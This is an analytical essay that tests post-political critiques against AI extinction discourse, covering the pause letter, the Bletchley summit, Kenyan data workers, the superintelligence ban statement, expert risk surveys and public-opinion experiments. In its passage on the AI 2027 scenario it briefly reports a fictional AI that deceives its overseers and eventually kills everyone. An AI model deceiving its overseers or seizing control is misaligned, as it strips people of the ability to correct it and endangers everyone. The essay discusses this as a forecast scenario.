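The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It makes a democratic objection, that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders," but assigns much of the work to those same leaders. Laboratories and independent experts would write safety protocols during the pause, outside experts would audit them, and developers would help policymakers design new regulators and liability rules. Governments would impose a moratorium only if the laboratories didn't quickly agree to stop, and the letter states no role for voters.

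The letter's proposed protocols were supposed to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Jurors, who need no expertise, apply that standard in British and American criminal trials, but under the letter's proposal auditors would apply it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several organizations. Everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. By the end of March, more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. The institute was addressing "a very small pool of actors". It believed that these companies "themselves would like a pause" but felt unable to stop alone, which would make them partners trapped in a race rather than adversaries.

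Some of the researchers whose work the letter cited rejected it. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, who said that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. Mitchell's suspicion is reasonable in his case but less so for most of the professors who signed, since they were not building rival models. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, she and her co-authors traced the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations" and asked for rules against exploitative labour practices. They name an opponent, which the letter does only in its remark about unelected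 leaders.

The institute's precedent was the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA after voluntarily halting some of them. What followed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is closer to what Rancière means by politics, because residents took part in the decision. When Harvard planned a new laboratory for such experiments in 1976, the city council held public hearings and imposed a moratorium. It then appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom worked in the field. After months of testimony, the board allowed the research with extra safeguards, which the council made law in 1977. The residents' conclusion was fairly close to the biologists' own view.

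No leading AI company paused.

### Who counted at Bletchley Park

The British government hosted companies and other governments at a summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said it would invite a small number of countries, academics, companies and civil society representatives "who have already done thinking in this area". In Rancière's terms, this criterion made knowledge a title to speak. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported practical reasons for the short list as well: Matt Clifford, one of the organizers, cited the small venue and the wish for a focused meeting.

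The UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, 27 governments besides the host, and seven international organizations, but no trade unions. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, helped coordinate an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in which more than 100 organizations and individuals complained that the summit had marginalized "the communities and workers most affected by AI" and was too concerned with remote existential risks. The signatories included union confederations that represent tens of millions of workers.

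The list was broader than the protest suggests. It included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, all known for their work on present harms, and AI Now was also among the protesters. So the summit was open to critics of its agenda if they were researchers. It had places for people who study how employers use algorithms to dismiss staff, but not for any organization representing the staff. IFOW, a British research institute on work, mentions a People's Panel for members of the public, held outside the summit as a fringe event. Participants pointed out that people often don't know an automated system has discriminated against them and so can't challenge it. Rancière would still call this arrangement police, his term for an order that assigns people their places and decides who gets heard.

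The UK government told Parliament that 28 governments had signed a declaration to work together on AI "in the interest of all humanity". Companies agreed to let governments examine their most advanced models, Britain announced a safety institute to do so, and Bengio was to chair an international report on the risks. An assessment in The Conversation says that the theme of safety had risked turning regulation into a technical problem for industry and government experts. It calls this worry "somewhat misplaced", since the declaration also covered human rights, fairness and privacy. But it also calls safety a "politically neutral banner" under which different factions could meet. The declaration didn't rank its many values, the assessment notes, so somebody still has to choose between fairness and rapid innovation if they conflict.

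Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues contrast the talk of a turning point for humankind with the results, which were mostly voluntary commitments and institutes with few powers. They ask who "actually has their hands on the wheel". Swyngedouw's theory predicts this combination of talk of enormous danger, modest remedies and no change in ownership. But agreements that both the United States and China will sign are usually modest whatever the subject, so the weak results aren't good evidence that the apocalyptic framing caused them.

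### The workers who label the data

Scale AI, an American company that supplies labeled data to AI developers, was on the Bletchley summit's list, but no organization of data labelers was. People who rate a chatbot's answers are literally doing alignment work, because their judgments help teach it how to behave and have made models safer. The summit's organizers invited alignment researchers for their thinking about safety, but not these workers. Garibay-Petersen and her colleagues argue that talk of "humanity" hides such workers and makes it harder for them to organize, because a group has to see itself as separate before it can act.

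Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Nairobi, Kenya, had labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI paid their employer, the outsourcing firm Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. On 1 May, more than 150 people who had worked on ChatGPT, Facebook and TikTok met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. In July, four former ChatGPT workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their conditions and regulate this kind of outsourcing.

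More than 180 Facebook moderators had meanwhile sued Meta and its contractors over their dismissal. Meta argued that it didn't employ them and that Kenyan courts couldn't hear a case against it. In June 2023 a judge ruled provisionally that Meta was their principal employer, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the company could be sued in Kenya. The Kenyan government, which took part in the Bletchley summit, did not reliably represent these workers. In 2024 the leader of the governing majority in the Senate proposed a law to make local outsourcing firms, rather than their foreign clients, liable for such claims.

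The Kenyan case meets part of Rancière's standard. Nobody had consulted the moderators, and they turned a complaint about pay and trauma into a dispute over whom a technology company must answer to. The companies had treated them as a contractor's staff, but they demanded to be heard as Meta's own staff. However, they spoke mainly for people who do this work, not for the public, and they didn't change the argument about extinction. They also relied on the courts, which are part of the established order, though they had to fight even to be heard there.

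### A prohibition with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute demanded far more than it had in 2023. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the first signatories. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed as well.

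The statement is not addressed to anyone, but only governments could enforce a prohibition. This would go well beyond managing side effects, because it would end what several companies call their main project. Carbon trading, by comparison, left companies free to sell the same fuels at a higher cost. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, but none of them signed this statement. The companies and their critics stopped agreeing when the demand became expensive for the companies. By the test drawn from Mouffe, that is a political dispute, although a prohibition would leave ownership unchanged.

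The second condition departs from the pause letter. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public still said no, the prohibition would stay. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes Russell calling the statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which describes only the first condition. People might reject even a safe superintelligence because they didn't want to lose their work to it or didn't want its owners to become so powerful, and safety measures would not address those objections.

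But the statement doesn't specify who would measure public support, how strong it must be, or which public counts. A vote in the United States would leave out the data workers in Nairobi. "Buy-in" is also a business term for getting people to accept someone else's plan. The public could block the plan, but the condition gives it no way to propose another, such as a publicly owned system or a different division of the profits.

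So far the public has spoken mostly through opinion polls, which Rancière distrusts. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of 2,000 American adults thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never exist. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the figure into 30 percent who said never and 34 percent who would accept it once it was safe. The institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre said that nobody building these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK" and that the institute had asked, though its poll sampled only Americans.

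The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95 percent of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. Only 5 percent had chosen development "as quickly as possible", so his 95 percent includes everyone who was undecided or preferred an ordinary commercial pace. The pollster, Bryson Gillette, counts 16 percent as "bought in" to superhuman AI under current conditions and another 16 percent as ambiguous in the full results, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The wording of the options matters too. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of 1,007 likely voters preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no rules. The people who write the questions will have considerable power if polls are to decide whether the public has agreed.

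Two other results in the 2025 poll complicate Swyngedouw's argument. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents ranked international scientific organizations first, national regulators second, independent scientific organizations third and the companies fourth. Citizens with a veto might therefore hand much of the decision back to experts. That would be a democratic choice if they could later reverse it, whereas Swyngedouw objects to experts taking over without a democratic choice. The poll also found that 65 percent of respondents considered the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI a good reason not to develop it, compared with 66 percent for possible human extinction.

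Some of the experts have also broken with the people they are supposed to be advising, which makes them poor examples of experts lending their authority to an elite. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2025 statement, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticize it, although he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. The company later dropped the requirement. Mitchell is also a poor example, since Google dismissed her in 2021 after a dispute that began over the paper the pause letter later cited.

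People who speak from conscience and expertise still don't all get the same hearing. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) introduced a letter, published on 8 May, in which 16 women and nonbinary experts, many from the Global South, objected that news media relied on wealthy white men to explain the harms of AI. They described former technology executives as "fly-by-night activists" who had already profited from the systems they now criticized. That description is unfair to Kokotajlo, who put his own money at risk a year later, but the complaint about attention is harder to dismiss. The New York Times reported Hinton's departure on 1 May, and news organizations around the world followed. Far fewer people heard that the moderators in Nairobi had voted to form their union the same day.

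## Where the comparison with climate change fails

Campaigners who tell governments to listen to climate scientists can point to those scientists' agreement that the planet is warming, mostly because of greenhouse gases that people have released. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by a scholar of world politics, notes that scientists still disagree over the speed and amount of change, "but not over its reality". There is no comparable agreement about extinction from AI. The two dangers also differ in who gives the warnings, what lies beyond the catastrophe, what the remedy would disturb and what rival states stand to gain. Some of these differences weaken the post-political critique of AI risk, and others support it.

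### Experts who disagree about the danger itself

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered one version of the question gave a median of 5 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high figures, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, also disagree widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate as below 0.01 percent, whereas Bengio spoke in 2023 of a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

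Newer surveys haven't settled the matter. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of experts in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Extinction would be less likely. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of existential risk specialists gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 from any cause, but people who thought the risk negligible were unlikely to attend.

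Some of the disagreement among experts comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for MIRI's point that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources and control. Experts who learned about it might raise their estimates of the risk or find it unconvincing.

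Other researchers object to asking for probabilities at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed the existential-risk perspective. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends its results by pointing out that four wordings produced similar medians, three of 5 percent and one of 10 percent. The similar medians are a good answer to the worry about one badly worded question, but not to Dietterich's complaint, which applies to all four wordings.

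*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that included an open question about what one thing most worried researchers about AI. The survey as a whole received 4,260 usable responses. Only 3 percent named existential risk, compared with about 11 percent for malicious use and 9 percent for misinformation. This is consistent with the median estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction, since someone can hold that estimate and still worry more about fraud, which is certain. The answers are more than two years old, but they make it hard to claim that AI researchers as a profession are warning of extinction.

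Swyngedouw's argument starts from settled climate science, which he says politicians misuse to close the debate on policy. The argument lacks that starting point when applied to AI, because the science is not settled, and a Turing Award winner is among those who reject the claim about extinction.

Two parts of the argument still hold. First, advocates don't need agreement on the probability, because they can multiply even a small one by the number of people alive. With about eight billion people, LeCun's upper figure of 0.01 percent comes to 800,000 expected deaths, so anyone who gives a number above zero can seem committed to urgent action. But the calculation doesn't determine which action to take or who should take it. Second, a dispute over the number can take up the whole discussion. Two television guests arguing over whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent may never ask who chose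 to take that risk.

Climate politics also needed less certainty than Swyngedouw implies. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* quotes the political scientist Bentley Allan, who argues that climate scientists set the agenda by describing a threat to security that was potentially catastrophic but still very uncertain in size and timing. If he is right, climate change and AI risk differ less than a comparison of the evidence suggests.

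Language models, unlike people, show a consensus on extinction from AI. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 models and got a median of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. In 88 percent of the answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI, and it was almost never malicious use by people. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing human texts, including published surveys, and warns that they may convey a consensus "that does not exist among humans". A single moderate number and a nonhuman culprit are close to what Swyngedouw would expect a post-political consensus to contain. Kauk's results don't show whether people who ask a chatbot about the danger adopt its answer.

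Experts agree more about responsibility. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and AI developers, governments and other regulators the most responsible for addressing the risks. This division doesn't fit well with the idea of a single humanity facing a common threat.

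### Companies that warn about their own product

Exxon's scientists forecast global warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s, but the company spent years telling the public that the science was too uncertain to act on. Climate campaigners could therefore easily find an opponent. The heads of AI companies, by contrast, say that their own product might be disastrous. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), quotes Altman and Amodei, who are both still building AI. Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent.

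In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls executives' warnings of extinction "a strategy for power". He thinks these executives present themselves as reluctant guardians, the only people who understand the danger well enough to handle it, and that this role requires enormous investment, little regulation and decisions in few hands. In his account, each company then points to a rival that might be less careful, so going faster looks responsible. Its safety team gives it moral cover, because ordinary regulation seems trivial beside research on preventing extinction. He also thinks that once people accept that superintelligence is inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it.

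O'Sullivan's best evidence is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. The board belonged to a non-profit whose duty was to humanity. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity". The episode does show that the interests of investors and employees prevailed over talk of humanity when the two conflicted. But some people may have meant that talk, since the directors who lost had tried to use their powers.

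O'Sullivan's claim that executives warned of extinction to escape regulation is weaker. One of his own examples, the American executive order of 2023, placed its strongest requirements on companies training the largest models. If the executives wanted to escape regulation, their warnings did little to achieve it. He also complains that governments concentrated on future systems and neglected present harms, but that complaint concerns which rules they wrote rather than whether companies escaped regulation.

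There is also decent evidence that at least some of the warnings are sincere. Altman made the remark about the greatest threat in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed. That May he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email was private, and became public only through their later lawsuit, so he was not writing to impress the public. More recently, as Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, which is a strange thing to tell customers. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model, and some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel took this as a sign that governments would soon restrict such models.

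Yet the 2015 email also supports O'Sullivan. In it, Altman treats the development of AI as inevitable and a rival as less trustworthy, and concludes that his own side should build it. The two readings are compatible, because a person can fully believe a warning and also find that it justifies what he wanted to do. For post-political theory, the motive matters less than the position. Even a sincere guardian is unelected, and he may be harder to remove than a cynical one, who would give way once the role began to hurt his interests.

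This difference strengthens the critique more than any other. A campaigner who accuses an AI company of endangering the world may find that its chief executive agrees and asks for help. Mouffe thinks politics needs an opponent, but here the opponent agrees with the campaigner while the company's ownership and plans stay the same. Still, the companies can't control how others use the admission. MIRI quotes Altman and Amodei in support of a treaty that would stop them, which no campaigner could have done with Exxon's advertisements.

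### A promised paradise and a date

The climate apocalypse that Swyngedouw describes leads to no better world, but stories about AI usually do. "Apocalyptic AI" (2008), by the religion scholar Robert Geraci, compares the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers. Geraci found that the futurists' books describe a corrupt present world and a perfect future one, where people would have new bodies because they had moved their minds into machines.

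In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to present warnings and divides apocalyptic stories into six stages: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a point at which humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs, superintelligence threatens everyone, and the AI researcher who solves alignment takes the place of God. Thelot then asks who gets to be saved, and suspects it will be those who can afford the technology.

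The part about the rescuer is useful because it shows how a story of salvation can give experts authority. But Thelot is wrong to treat the resemblance to scripture as a reason to give the warnings less weight in policy. Nuclear war also resembles the Book of Revelation, and it is still a real danger. The resemblance is also imperfect. In Revelation, believers reach the kingdom through the tribulation, whereas most people who fear superintelligence see extinction and paradise as alternative outcomes.

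Amodei described the better alternative in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He thinks powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, which might mean cures for most diseases and much longer lives. He says he dislikes it when company leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, though his own essay can sound somewhat similar. Experts outside the companies take a modest version of the promise seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel's forecasts suggest that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy. The panel's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe also rises from 2 to 10 percent if progress is rapid.

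Swyngedouw's complaint that climate politics has no positive project doesn't carry over to AI, which comes with the promise of a better world. But researchers and companies supply that world, and everyone else receives it. The promise can even make people's present demands look pointless. O'Sullivan asks why anyone would bother to reorganize the workplace if work itself might soon disappear. A union that wants limits on how software times warehouse workers would have to explain why the workers shouldn't just wait for their jobs to disappear. The promise may also persuade people to let companies take a greater risk.

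The dates of AI forecasts matter more for the theory. O'Sullivan's account of these forecasts resembles Swyngedouw's "apocalypse forever", because since the middle of the last century experts have been promising human-level machines within a couple of decades. But some forecasters now give dates precise enough to be proved wrong. The best known are in Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published on 3 April 2025. In it, AI takes over the coding at a leading American company, speeds up the company's research and reaches superintelligence within 2027. In one ending the company races on and the AI eventually kills everyone, while in the other the company slows down, regains control and leaves a small committee in charge of the technology. Kokotajlo and his colleagues called 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were later.

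Those dates have since moved in both directions:

- During 2025 the forecasters' estimates drifted later, as FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) records. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had always expected a slower pace.
- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario's figures for 2025 and found progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75 percent.
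- By April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's.
- On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress down.

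The November forecast relies heavily on one estimate. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. That implies AI sped up progress by a factor of roughly 2^0.8, or 1.7, which is about five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so by the same arithmetic AI's contribution could be anywhere between 1.2 and 2.4 times.

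Other experts expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted in the spring that most of the panel would agree by 2050 that artificial general intelligence existed. Recent results support the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that experts, the public and, most of all, professional forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

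These forecasts differ from a prophecy that is only ever postponed, which would fit Swyngedouw's description. The forecasters moved their dates later, then earlier again, and publicly checked their own predictions. But such checks only test predictions about when the technology will arrive. Whether superintelligence arrived in 2027 or was delayed until 2035, the date wouldn't show whether it was safe. MIRI's claim that it would kill people can be tested only after someone builds it, when the result might come too late to be of much use.

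The dates weaken the charge that the apocalypse never comes. But nearer dates strengthen the worry of Garibay-Petersen and her colleagues that urgency favours companies and officials over parliaments.

### Stopping something nobody has built

To stop warming, governments have to replace most of the world's power stations, vehicles, boilers and steelworks. Miners lose their jobs, and oil companies have to leave valuable reserves in the ground. Swyngedouw complains that governments chose remedies that avoided most of this disruption. A ban on superintelligence would avoid nearly all of it without evading the problem, because superintelligence doesn't exist. Many countries banned human cloning before anyone had managed it, and those bans left the social order intact.

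A ban on superintelligence looks like a perfect post-political remedy. It would leave today's AI in place, including the software that manages warehouse workers, and a few companies would still own the best models. The experts in the Delphi study thought that even with practical safeguards, five risks would each have more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic. One of the five risks was inequality and unemployment, and another was the centralization of power. The ban would keep both from growing in some ways, but it wouldn't reverse what has already happened.

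A ban would still hurt some powerful people. O'Sullivan cites OpenAI's $500 billion valuation and Microsoft's $13 billion investment, and argues that only the promise of superintelligence can explain such sums for companies that haven't shown they can support themselves. If he is right, a ban would take away much of what investors thought they had bought. But a small group would lose a fortune it expected to make, whereas ending the use of coal takes existing wages from whole towns. This is one reason to expect less popular resistance to a ban.

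The comparison also exposes a difficulty in Swyngedouw's standard, by which he judges a remedy by how much of the social order it leaves in place. Superintelligence, if it arrived and people survived it, would probably change work, wealth and government more than any climate policy has. By his standard, letting AI companies go ahead would therefore be more radical than stopping them. Few critics of capitalism would accept this, because a handful of executives would have chosen the change for everyone. So the amount of change can't be what makes a remedy political. Who decides on the change matters more, and a ban does better than carbon trading in that respect.

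A ban can also be combined with other measures. O'Sullivan lists international limits on the most dangerous research alongside public or cooperative ownership of computing power and citizens' assemblies with real authority. The difference in remedies therefore strengthens the critique of people who want only a ban.

### A rival state as the enemy

Countries usually struggle to agree on cutting emissions because each would like the others to bear the cost. They also worry about competitors, as American senators did when they voted in 1997 against a treaty that exempted developing countries. But no government believes that burning its coal first would let it dominate the world. If Aschenbrenner is right about the advantage superintelligence would bring, a state that holds back on AI has to fear defeat as well as expense.

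Talk about AI often casts China as the enemy, while talk about the climate mostly has no such enemy. An argument can appeal to "humanity", which was supposed to have no human enemy, and still call for beating a rival. In his essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei also calls for a coalition of democracies to stay ahead of its rivals and deny them advanced chips. The more power people attribute to superintelligence, the more frightening it is if the other side gets it first, so a warning meant to unite humanity can become a reason to race.

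O'Sullivan thinks the AI race with China closes off cooperation and regulation, because it makes haste look patriotic and lets national security override democratic debate. This fits well with what Žižek calls "ultra-politics", in which political conflict is recast as war. An American who wants public ownership of AI, or a town that doesn't want a data centre, may be accused of helping China. In Mouffe's terms, antagonism toward a foreign enemy leaves little room for people to treat their domestic opponents as legitimate adversaries.

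China is a real rival, but people who invoke it tend to exaggerate the threat. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in 2026, in a section headed "China Wakes Up". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that this had apparently not happened by August. On one general index of ability, the best Chinese models were about four months behind the American ones, close to the scenario's six, though the index may understate the gap. It is also unclear whether winning the race would protect what it is meant to defend. The United States is one of eight democracies among the ten largest economies, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid.

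Some writers who warn of extinction treat the AI race as the result of people's choices. In the ending of *AI 2027* in which everyone dies, a small group of officials and executives has seen evidence that the AI is deceiving them, but they vote to continue because China is close behind. The scenario presents the deaths as the result of a decision that the group could have made differently.

The rivalry thus counts against Swyngedouw's picture of humanity as having no enemies, but it supports the wider claim that fear pushes conflict over ownership out of domestic politics. The table summarizes the evidence for and against the comparison for each of the five differences.

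| How AI differs from climate change | Effect on the post-political critique |
|---|---|
| Experts disagree about the danger itself | Weakens it, because no settled science can close the debate |
| Companies warn about their own product | Strengthens it, because likely opponents speak as guardians |
| The story includes a paradise and dates | Mostly weakens it, though near dates favour those in power |
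| A ban would stop something not yet built | Strengthens it against those who want only a ban |
| Rival states race for the technology | Weakens the claim about a united humanity, strengthens the one about conflict at home |

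## Experiments on whether extinction warnings crowd out other concerns

The post-political critique claims, among other things, that talk of extinction changes what people argue about. Researchers have tested one part of this claim, the distraction hypothesis, which holds that attention to existential risk from AI draws attention away from AI's present harms. A 2023 editorial in Nature made this argument, and many critics of biased or exploitative AI systems agree. They reason that the public, journalists and legislators can follow only so many problems at once.

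People have to notice a problem before they can fight over it politically, but noticing it isn't enough. Someone can worry constantly about losing a job to AI and still regard the loss as a matter for economists, or as nobody's choice. Evidence that extinction warnings distract people from other problems would therefore support Swyngedouw's argument, but finding no distraction wouldn't refute it, because the warnings could still change how people think about the problems they notice.

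### Five headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans.

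One group in each study read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three scales: whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

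The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | < 0.01 |
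| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | < 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, and only one of the seven results for immediate harms points towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. Distraction might well work this way, since a biased hiring program can seem minor beside the end of humanity. But the effect narrowly missed significance and didn't appear in the larger Study 3.

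The uncorrected p-values for Study 3 imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points on the ten-point scales, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ratings of immediate harms is unlikely. But the difference between −0.42 and +0.11 is larger than chance would usually produce, and Study 3 had no British participants, so a distraction effect in Britain remains possible.

Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which suggests that some of them weren't picturing human extinction.

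In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes, more cautiously than the article's title, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The experiments support little more than that. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas newspaper readers have seen such warnings for more than three years. The fieldwork also dates from 2024, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals with this worry has risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, with almost no change among conservatives.

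Longer exposure can change people's views much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent, and people who knew least about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates most. An audience that starts at 50 percent is hardly typical, and a higher estimate of this risk doesn't show whether people came to care less about others.

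The article concentrates on the three ratings, but Hoes and Gilardi recorded 19 outcomes across the studies. Some are closer to politics, including support for AI governance and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development, though none of the listed outcomes covers who should own or control AI. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so other researchers can check whether extinction headlines changed what people wanted done.

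### Warnings that fail to mobilize

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction from AI have rather little power over the public, whereas Swyngedouw thinks images of catastrophe have extraordinary power. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

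Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger outside their experience, but they acknowledge having no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

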